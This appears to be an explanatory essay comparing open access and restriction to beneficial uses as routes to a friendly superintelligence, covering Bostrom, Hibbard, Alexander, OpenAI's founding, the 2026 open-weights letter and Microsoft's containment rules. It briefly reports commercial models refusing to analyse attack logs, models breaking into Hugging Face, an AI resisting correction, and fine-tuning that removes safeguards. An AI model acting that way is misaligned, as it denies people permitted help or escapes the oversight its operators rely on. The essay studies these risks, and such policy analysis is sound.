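# Open access and restriction to beneficial uses as routes to a friendly superintelligence

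## What friendliness, open access and restricted use mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It could do great good or great harm, and people have argued for decades about how to get the good. One common proposal is to give everyone access to the system, so that no company or government has it to itself. Another is to allow it only beneficial work, such as curing disease.

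Each of these covers several policies, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. "Access for everyone" could mean publishing the whole system for anyone to copy or selling a cheap subscription. "Only beneficial work" could describe a system whose knowledge is limited to medicine, or one with knowledge of nearly everything that refuses some requests.

### Superintelligence and Friendly AI

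The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines it as an intellect that is far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community can do things that no single person could, but it does not qualify either, because it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it. Bostrom mentioned domain-specific systems, which are superhuman in only one field, but set them aside. They matter a good deal to anyone who wants an AI that only does medicine.

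Superintelligence inspires both hope and worry because its abilities would be so broad. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop most of the technologies that people can now foresee, including ways to eliminate ageing and disease, and weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. Knowledge and tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called "dual use", and a system that is good at nearly everything is dual use almost by definition.

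"Friendly AI" is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals (Yudkowsky 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*). The term describes behaviour and implies no particular inner design, so a Friendly AI need not feel anything like human affection. Yudkowsky added a condition that many casual uses of the term leave out: the friendliness must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would then break down as the AI improved. He also advised designers to be cautious and assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force. By that standard, an AI that is harmless only because it is confined is not yet a Friendly AI.

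Descriptions of what a Friendly AI would do remain vague. Yudkowsky included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" in a summary for human readers, but said that it would not work as an instruction to a machine. Bostrom left open how an AI should divide its kindness between different people and other creatures, but he argued that all humans should get a significant share. He thought that if the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life, so the exact split matters less than making sure that everyone gets something.

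### Guaranteed, likely, or merely likelier

The question of whether a policy "would make superintelligence friendly" can mean three things. If P(F | X) is the probability of a friendly outcome when the world adopts policy X, someone might claim that X guarantees the outcome, so that P(F | X) is 1 or very near it; that X makes the outcome likely, so that P(F | X) is above one half; or only that X is better than the alternatives, so that P(F | X) is greater than P(F | Y) for every other policy Y on offer.

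Few people who have studied the problem closely claim they can guarantee that a superintelligence will be friendly. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, identified three obstacles to proving that a design is friendly. The proof would probably need large advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, somebody would have to formalise those as well. Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an open-source AI, settled for designs that are "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer about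 how to guarantee safety.

The comparative claim is much easier to defend, but readers can easily mistake it for a stronger one. Suppose that a friendly outcome has a 10% chance if everyone gets access and a 20% chance if the AI may do only beneficial work. Restriction then doubles the chance of a friendly outcome but still fails 80% of the time. A comparison also depends on which alternatives it includes. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He was comparing this with a world that faces other dangerous technologies first, without a superintelligence to help, and his conclusion doesn't imply that the risk is low.

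### Forms of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A developer can therefore be very open in one respect and closed in another, although people often talk as though an AI were simply open or closed. None of these dimensions has an obvious maximum. Bostrom pointed out that even a laboratory that publishes everything could go further by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its offices, or by hiring out its staff to help rival groups.

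The oldest form of openness in AI is open research, in which a developer publishes its methods and results so that outsiders can check the reasoning and improve on it. To get a working system, outsiders still have to write the software, gather the data and pay for the computing.

Publishing source code, the programs that train and run the system, spares them only the first of those jobs. Bostrom noted that if everybody has the same code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. For a large modern system those differences are enormous, and a university department with the complete training code of a leading model could not afford to use it.

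A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. With open weights, anyone who has suitable hardware can run the finished model, study its insides and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Fine-tuning can add abilities, but it can also remove safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back.

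With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests and receive answers. This is enough for most people, who only want to use the model. But they cannot inspect or change the weights, and the developer can monitor what users do, refuse their requests or close their accounts. Gated access is a narrower form of hosted access in which the developer offers stronger capabilities only to vetted users.

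An outsider might also get a say in governance, including what the developer builds, when it releases a system and which uses it permits. This requires no access to technical material. Bostrom discussed a weaker form, openness about a project's goals, plans and governance structure, which lets outsiders supervise the project without making decisions. He generally welcomed it, arguing that rivals who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. He was also positive about publishing safety techniques, provided that this doesn't reveal too much else. So a laboratory could share its safety methods and give the public seats on its board while keeping its weights secret, or it could publish its weights without disclosing its plans.

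"Open source" has a stricter meaning than "open weights". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, a developer must release the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must be free to study, modify and share the system, and to use it "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". A licence that allowed use only for medical research would not meet this definition.

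### Three ways to restrict use

Restricted use means a rule or design that confines an AI to approved purposes. It can limit what the system is able to do, what it is willing to do, or who may use it.

Building a domain-specific system restricts its use by limiting what it is able to do. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins will not plan a cyberattack, because it has never learned anything about computers. Suleyman proposed a "humanist superintelligence" made up of systems that tend to be domain-specific and have limited autonomy, with medical diagnosis as his leading example. He argued that such systems pose less severe problems of control. It is hard, though, to know where a domain ends. Goertzel and Pitt believed that there is a real conceptual difference between narrow and general AI, but they could not see how to test for it rigorously. They cited a workshop at which a dozen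 experts had tried to devise such tests and had reached no definitive conclusion. Suleyman's own list of applications includes one that is hard to call domain-specific, a companion for everyone that helps with learning, work and daily life.

Developers of general systems mostly restrict use by training the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters that block dangerous questions or answers. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model. These restrictions also block some legitimate requests, because a vaccine researcher's question can look a lot like one from someone who wants to spread a disease. When the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it advertised about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than with the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

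The same release also limits who can use a model. Alongside Fable 5.2, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin describes as the same underlying model at the same price, with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can pay for Fable, but Mythos is only for organisations that pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes and business customers who reach it through a particular security product. Anthropic combines limits on uses with limits on users by giving vetted users a model that refuses less than the public one. At present, the company decides who counts as vetted.

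### The control problem and the political problem

If engineers succeed in building a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner wants, and the owner is a dictator, the result is a dictatorship with a superintelligence at its service. A superintelligence can also do great harm when its owners want to help everybody, if the engineers make a mistake in its goals. Bostrom's well-known example is an AI whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

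Bostrom distinguishes the control problem, which is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people and institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. A friendly outcome requires solving both, so its chance under any policy can't be higher than the chance of solving the harder problem. If a policy gives a 70% chance of solving the control problem, and a 70% chance of solving the political problem once control is solved, the chance of solving both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

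Yudkowsky imagined, as an ideal, an AI that would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Such an AI would not obey a dictator, but politics would still matter, because somebody must first choose to build it rather than one loyal to its makers, and that is a political choice.

On their face, both policies are rules about who may use the AI and for what, which places them mainly on the political side. Neither provides a method for making the system do what its designers intend, so they could help with the control problem only indirectly.

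### How the two policies conflict

Limits on use need someone to enforce them, and a developer that releases its model openly can no longer do so. A developer that hosts its model can refuse a request for a weapon, but it cannot control what copies do once the weights are public. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose. Some versions of the two policies conflict less. Everyone could have access to a hosted model that refuses harmful requests, but only for as long as the host allowed it. A domain-specific system could in principle be both open and limited, because its copies would have the same limits. For a general system with open weights, though, giving everyone access conflicts with preventing misuse, and a person who favours both has to say which matters more.

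### The leading systems in late 2026

No existing system meets Bostrom's definition, although the best ones now exceed the best humans at some things. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its researcher Noam Brown wrote that $20 a month now bought a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Brown works for the seller, but independent users also rate the model's raw ability highly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, credited it with very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Bostrom's definition requires general wisdom as well as scientific creativity, so by this account Astra falls well short.

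The strongest models are widely available, but only as hosted services. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships in November, and TecAdmin lists all of them as hosted only, with closed weights. Other developers publish their weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro early that month, and the French company Mistral did the same with Mistral Large 4, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. Kimi is close behind the leaders on some tasks but further behind overall. Artificial Analysis (2026), whose index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, put it at 46 in late October, 12 points below the best closed model. Most people therefore use the most capable AI through hosted services, on terms that three American companies set and can change.

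## The case for giving everyone access

People who want everyone to have access to powerful AI mostly worry about who will own it. They fear an AI that does exactly what its developer wants, because the developer will be a company or a government with its own interests. In Bostrom's terms, they fear the political problem more than the control problem. Researchers writing open-source AI first made this argument nearly twenty years ago. The founders of OpenAI funded and popularised it in 2015, and more than 270 companies and organisations signed a version of it in the summer of 2026.

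### Distrust of self-appointed elites

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the case for giving everyone access at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard (2008) predicted that machines would do every job more efficiently than people, making the machines' owners very rich while nearly everyone else lost the means to earn a living. People might also buy artificial extensions for their own brains. Those who could afford only cheap ones would not understand the languages of those with better ones, and would in effect drop out of politics. Hibbard thought people should worry as much about a small group using AI to rule everybody else as about the conflict between machines and humanity that is usual in stories about dangerous AI.

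Hibbard took his remedy from ordinary politics. Legislators act for voters and executives act for shareholders, but anyone who acts for others may start serving themselves. The people they represent can prevent this only if they can see what their agents are doing. Hibbard argued that the designers of a superhuman AI, and whoever pays for it, act for all of humanity whether they like it or not, because the results will affect everyone. The law doesn't treat them as humanity's agents, and with so much at stake they will be strongly tempted to cheat. He wanted law and public opinion to recognise them as agents and require them to publish their designs.

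Governments keep the details of nuclear weapons secret, and this has probably been good for everyone, but Hibbard thought it was a poor argument for restricting AI. Nuclear weapons are only good for killing people, he argued, and a ruling group that used them would wreck its own economy and lose its legitimacy, so it has reasons to hold back. A group that used AI selfishly would lose nothing and gain power, and it could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. This is a good argument against trusting a monopoly, but it doesn't apply to accidents.

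Goertzel and Pitt were also sceptical of any self-appointed elite that claims to know what is best for everyone, even if its members are "genuine saints". But they claimed much less than Hibbard. They offered their preference for open development as an intuition, acknowledged arguments on the other side, and thought it impossible to weigh the two sides rigorously. They believed neither approach could guarantee a friendly AI, and hoped only to improve the odds.

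### More reviewers find more flaws

Linus's law, a saying among open-source programmers, holds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Goertzel and Pitt expected the same to be true of AI. In their experience, closed projects rarely get criticism as thorough as public ones, and outside theorists can't point out flaws in a design they haven't seen.

Hibbard connected this to a dispute about proof. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI whose friendliness mathematicians could prove, but the AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Hibbard agreed with Legg, and he did not see how anyone could prove something about an AI's intentions alone, since the AI has to carry them out in the physical world. If proof is impossible, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Openness helps even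 if proof is possible, because mathematicians often find errors in each other's published proofs, and outsiders could check that the finished program meets the conditions the proof assumes.

Ben Goertzel later made the bolder claim that openness changes what people build. In *Transparent AGI* (Goertzel 2016), he argued that a large and varied community would produce a more robust and beneficial AI than a company would. Even harmless commercial goals lead developers to overlook some promising ideas and some risks. Volunteers will also look after parts of a system that no company's business depends on. So an AI that nobody owns may also be better than one that a small group owns.

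If he is right, openness could reduce the total risk even if it makes a malicious disaster more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that openness raises the chance that a malicious group causes a disaster from 5% to 10%, but lowers the chance that a well-meaning developer causes one by accident from 20% to 10%. Ignoring the chance that both happen, the total risk falls from 25% to 20%.

The evidence that openness makes an AI more robust is weak. Goertzel only strongly suspected that it does, and his main example was Linux, the open-source operating system. Hibbard was pleasantly surprised by the generosity of the community around Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions that he made open source in 1989. But he called this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from software for drawing weather maps, which can't do much harm. Linux also differs from a modern AI because people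 write its code line by line and others can read it, while most of a modern AI's behaviour comes from trained weights that nobody can read in that way. Outsiders can still test an open model and experiment on its internals, but they are unlikely to spot a bad goal as easily as a programmer spots a bad line of code.

### Closed groups get robbed, subverted or split

Secrecy protects the public only if the secret stays with the right people. Goertzel and Pitt noted that somebody could subvert a secretive group's leadership, an outside party could take what it wants by force, or a member could defect for money or power, or because of a quarrel. They thought no group's confidence in its own immunity deserved to be taken very seriously. Goertzel added that companies have steady staff turnover and are bad at keeping secrets for long. If building an AGI takes years of small improvements, he expected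 the unfinished system to leak from any company, and he doubted that a government laboratory would do much better, given the number of spies.

Elon Musk made the same point a few months later. He told Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, that a very powerful AI could be dangerous even if its owner never misused it, because a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal it.

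Still, publication spreads a system more widely than a single theft does, and keeping it secret for two years before it leaks delays that spread by two years. Goertzel conceded that secrecy would make sense if AGI depended on one simple trick that gave whoever knew it a dramatic advantage, and if people could trust the group that knew it. He expected AGI to be a large, untidy system made of many parts instead.

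Goertzel and Pitt addressed the risk of malicious people using an open system by noting that terrorist groups make little use of existing public knowledge about many very dangerous technologies. People who join such groups can rarely turn published science into working machinery. This was reassuring in 2012, but it is less so for an AI that can do the engineering itself, because the AI would supply the skill these groups lack.

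### Many AIs checking one another

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and should be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. The original announcement qualified the call for broad distribution with the word "safely", which is missing from the version now on OpenAI's website. The copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quotes the words "possible safely".

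The founders had Google in mind as a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email, later made public through court proceedings, appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Over dinner, the founders discussed whether a few AI systems under big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. According to *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), they decided on many because competing systems would act as checks on each other. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

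Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. He expected many AIs to do the same to the occasional bad actor. He worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. In 2008, Hibbard had similarly hoped that "good guy" AIs would stop "bad guy" ones.

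For this to work, the AIs must be roughly equal, and they must do what their owners want. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, explicitly assumed rough equality when he told a fact-checker at *Wired* that agents with about the same capabilities could keep any bad one in check. Hibbard, one of the longest-standing advocates of openness, came to doubt that such equality would last. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2016), he predicted a world with a few large AIs, because the first ones will need enormous resources and will then earn money that buys more intelligence. He wanted openness so that the public could supervise those few.

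Musk's answer to the question of control was a fast connection between brain and computer, which he hoped would let people merge with their AIs, as they have already half merged with their phones. If anyone who wanted this could have it, there would be no separate AI to fear, because "we are the AI, collectively". This would require a brain interface far beyond any that exists, and it would have to arrive before superintelligence does. Musk called his plan only the best of the available alternatives and did not promise that it would work.

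### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published the best-known objection to OpenAI's plan, *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong threat, because asking who will "use" a superintelligence assumes that somebody can control it. Alexander considered this so far from certain that he said he would weep with joy and declare victory if Dr. Evil managed to control the first one.

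He described a different contest, between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test his system until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope has always been for an unfair race, in which the best researchers understand the danger and join Dr. Good, and Dr. Good gets far enough ahead to spend time on safety.

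Publication destroys that lead. Suppose that Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence three years before Dr. Amoral would have, and that he needs two years for testing. If he keeps his work secret, he finishes with a year to spare. If he publishes, and Dr. Amoral needs two months to get the design running on his own computers, Dr. Amoral switches on an untested superintelligence 22 months before Dr. Good is ready. In general, a careful team that keeps its work secret can finish testing if it takes less time than the team's lead. If the team publishes, testing must take less time than a rival needs to run the design, and that may be very little. Alexander concluded that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace for everyone.

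The argument depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. Alexander was worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in about a month. He wrote that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He also suspected that silly things limit human intelligence, such as the size of head that can fit through a birth canal. Computers have no such limits, so once engineers know the basic principles, adding hardware might be enough to make an AI far more intelligent. In a hard takeoff, many AIs would have no time to check one another, because the first would quickly become far more capable than the rest.

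Alexander also assumed that control is difficult. Computers do what people tell them, which is often not what they meant. When Google Maps directs a driver off a cliff, Google fixes the program, but a superintelligence with a mistaken goal might not let anyone fix it. Tests on an AI as smart as a cow may reveal little about how it will behave once it is smarter than its testers.

Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if progress is slow and control is easy. If progress is fast but control is easy, Dr. Evil becomes a real threat, and publishing the research gives it to him. Alexander paid less attention to the case where progress is slow and control is difficult. A careless developer could still do a lot of damage then, but the first failures would come from AIs weak enough for people to switch off. Other developers could learn from those failures, so publication would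 be a serious risk but not a fatal one.

The other half of Alexander's case was that concentrated power is not so terrible. Microsoft once looked unstoppable, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. Governments break up monopolies and regulate companies that exploit people. Even if Google took over the world, Alexander thought, that would be far less bad than human extinction. Many people will find this less reassuring than he did, especially if the government holds the monopoly. He also allowed that competition between careless developers might already be so intense that the founders were gambling on openness to bring more researchers to Dr. Good's side. In that case, he saw the project as an act of desperation.

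### The replies

On 2 January 2016 somebody emailed Alexander's article to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happens, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe one. He did not dispute this argument, and proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from the results. He thought sharing the science was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*.

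Within about three weeks of OpenAI's launch, the people behind it had accepted that Alexander's objection held under the conditions he described. They still supported access for everyone, but now meant sharing the benefits of AI rather than the research. But in 2023 Musk complained that OpenAI had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company" (Fortune, 2023). After he sued, OpenAI (2024) published the old exchange in its defence.

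Hibbard disputed the assumptions in his 2016 reply, arguing that only a few institutions would have enough computing power to build the first human-level AI. The first to succeed would already be using its computers efficiently, so it would have little room to improve explosively. An AI also needs knowledge, which it gets by interacting with the world, and that takes time. He pointed out that the number of steps from one neuron to another stays about the same across a ten-thousandfold range of mammal brain sizes, because neurons in bigger brains have more connections. If AIs are similar, adding neurons will get harder as they grow. Alexander and Hibbard both reasoned by analogy with animal brains and reached opposite conclusions, which is a reason not to rely on either analogy.

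If takeoff is slow and requires a lot of hardware, Dr. Amoral will also find it hard to hide. Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn so strongly against secret projects that governments would use AI to help find them and shut them down. He also asked how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. This question is hard for Alexander because his argument depends on a careful team using its lead for safety and behaving well once it has won.

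Hibbard was right about the hardware. OpenAI later said that by early 2017 its founders had realised an AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. But Hibbard's reply works better for published research than for open weights, because open weights spare Dr. Amoral the training, which is the most expensive part and the hardest to hide.

AI progress has so far been gradual enough for several companies to stay close together, as Hibbard expected, but it could speed up now that AI does part of the work of building AI. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Sutskever, asked the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

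### Control over one's own tools

On 24 July, four days before that appeal, a group of technology companies published a letter in favour of open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is mostly about business. Its signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition lowers prices and spreads the gains. They particularly emphasise control, because an organisation that runs its own copy can keep its data to itself, adapt the model to its needs and avoid being locked in to a supplier. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported an example from that month. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, and Hugging Face turned to open models that it could run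 itself.

The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models aren't safe either, since thieves can steal them and outsiders can't see them fail. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also want the law to protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and to deal separately with unlawful copying.

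Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign the letter. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and the total had passed 270 by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more wary position. Axios observed that a company's position on open weights tends to follow from how it makes money. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. These commercial interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they make the number of signatures weak evidence that the arguments are right. The letter also never mentions superintelligence. Its arguments concern models that people can already run, and a reason to let a hospital own its software does not automatically justify publishing a superintelligent model.

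### Naam's plural AI

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, does apply the argument to superintelligence. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a "Singleton" future, with one supreme AI, with a "Plural" one, in which nearly everyone has access to powerful AIs. The singleton is safe only if the most trustworthy people build it first and design it perfectly. In the plural future, safety comes from billions of capable people and from systems that check each other.

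In a November 2026 interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) called concentration of power the greatest risk. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to America at age three. His father discovered how much the Egyptian government had lied only when he could read uncensored books. Naam compares AI to the printing press rather than nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and that the Church needed full control over the presses. Naam says the pope was right to fear for the Church but not for the world, since Martin Luther soon used the press to break the Church's monopoly.

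Naam treats access as a matter of degree. He considers several competing companies with closed models much safer than one, and thinks open weights add further protection. He would also like developers to use their AIs to check one another's. Much of what he wants is therefore possible without open weights, as long as no single company wins. He accepts that people will misuse open models, as they have misused every technology, but he fears that the measures proposed to prevent this would help a would-be totalitarian.

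The comparison with printing is limited because a press does not act on its own initiative. Naam seems to recognise this. He said he would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Alexander believed in 2015 that one could. If Alexander was right, giving everyone a copy multiplies the number of people who can make a fatal mistake, and the others might not be able to undo it, however good their intentions.

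## The case for limiting powerful AI to beneficial uses

Naam's plan relies on people being able to undo one another's mistakes. Anyone who doubts this might prefer an AI that cannot make the worst mistakes, because it works on particular problems such as disease and does not act on plans of its own. People would then get cures without having to control a machine that outdoes them at everything. Mustafa Suleyman recently made a prominent case for this approach, and as head of Microsoft AI he has a large laboratory where he can try it.

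### Suleyman's argument

Suleyman published his case for "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, when he announced a new Microsoft team to build it. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how to contain an AI that keeps improving itself without limit.
2. Most of the benefit of advanced AI will come from solving particular problems.
3. AI that focuses on particular problems, with limited autonomy, is easier to contain.
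4. Developers should therefore build focused AI with limited autonomy, and not an open-ended superintelligence.

Suleyman uses "containment" to mean securing and controlling a system. He argues that a system's makers would have to contain it for ever, because it would keep getting smarter, and that every other company and government with such a system would have to do the same. Someone would also have to deal with criminals and "crazy garage tinkerers". Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. If the containment of one system has, to use an invented figure, a 1% chance of failing each year, a failure is more likely than not after 69 years, since 0.99 to the power of 69 is just under one half. If ten developers each run such a system, and their failures are independent, it takes only seven years. Developers might get better at containment with practice, but the systems would be getting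 smarter at the same time.

In January 2026 Suleyman distinguished containment from alignment (getting an AI to reflect human values and act in humanity's interests). He thinks containment has to come first. According to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026), he wrote that alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

He supports his claim about benefits with examples. In medicine, Microsoft's experimental diagnostic system did far better than doctors on a set of difficult published cases. In energy, he predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI helping to improve batteries, run electricity grids and make fusion work. None of this obviously requires a machine that chooses its own goals.

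If he is right, he can answer people who think that any delay to AI causes deaths. A manifesto from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025), called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If focused AI can provide nearly all the cures, limiting AI would cause few deaths. But if some cures need a general superintelligence, the objection is serious.

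Suleyman says little about why focused AI would be easier to contain, but there are good reasons to think so. A program that reads X-rays has a limited range of inputs and outputs, so testers can cover more of them. It contains no information about how to deceive an administrator or copy itself to another computer. A doctor who has to approve each recommendation may also catch its mistakes. The first two advantages depend on the system's knowledge really being narrow. Human approval can work for a system with any amount of knowledge, as long as people understand what it proposes.

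These reasons support only a modest conclusion, because an AI that is easier to contain may still escape. Suleyman's essay is inconsistent about how much risk would be avoided. In one passage he promises "all the goodness of science and invention" without the uncontrollable risks, but near the end he hopes only to avoid "some of the risks".

### Microsoft's models and its draft code

Microsoft's commitment to narrow systems was never very firm. On the day the essay appeared, Suleyman (2025) defined humanist superintelligence in *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* as advanced AI that remains controllable, aligned and in humanity's service. That definition doesn't limit the AI to particular domains, so an AI that could do everything would meet it if people could control it.

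In June 2026 Microsoft released seven new models. Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that the company was also building a "superintelligence lab", and that he expected the computing power used to train leading models to grow another thousandfold within three years. He told an interviewer that the new models were building blocks for superintelligence (Jungco, *Microsoft AI CEO*, 2026).

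One of the seven, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), it matches leading models on important tests of software engineering and is good at advanced mathematics. The company calls it a step towards humanist superintelligence, but an AI would also need these skills to help build its successors. The company's partnership with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, is closer to Suleyman's original idea. The two organisations plan to develop a leading health model and use it in Mayo's hospitals, according to Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026).

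In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models and gave the public six weeks to comment. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes the main rules. The code takes priority over the policies of the business that deploys a model, and those policies take priority over the user's instructions. Models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. They must not start goals of their own, give themselves more access, hide their actions from auditors or keep working after their authorisation expires. When they use other software, they should use only the access the task requires.

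Another rule forbids models to communicate in ways that ordinary people can't understand, whether in their own reasoning or with other AIs. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft also plans to test 15 kinds of behaviour. In one test, a model has to stop transferring files without deciding on its own to undo the transfers it has already made. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that if a model cannot finish a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task.

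These rules limit a model's autonomy and permissions much more than the subjects it can help with. Microsoft's code bans help with some things, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberattacks and mass surveillance of civilians, but it allows almost everything else. A rule that allowed only work such as curing disease would be much stricter, because a model would have to refuse to write an advertisement. Microsoft also acknowledges that some authorised organisations, including some in national security, may need capabilities that its ordinary settings don't provide.

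Microsoft says it is willing to give up some generality, autonomy or capability to keep control. Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* reported that Suleyman wrote in September, "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control". He has said less about giving up generality, even though he asked developers to do so when he first argued for domain-specific AI.

### Tools, services and Scientist AI

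Other researchers have proposed more definite limits. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that a very capable AI could be a tool instead of an agent. Both would work out which action best achieves some aim, but an agent would then take that action, while a tool would only describe it to the user, much as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. This limit on permissions is easy to understand but also easy to remove, since anyone who connects the tool to a program that carries out its recommendations has built an agent.

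Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to AI as a whole. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get superhuman abilities from a large collection of separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design an engine, others might look for faults in the design, and people would decide whether to build it. Drexler called the collection "comprehensive AI services". Some of the services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system rewriting itself.

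Drexler would limit AI services mostly through permissions, giving each service only the task and resources that people assign to it, and partly through training services for particular jobs. But he did not want to limit what the services can do together, which might be almost anything. His design therefore offers some protection against a runaway agent and much less against a person who orders the services to do something terrible.

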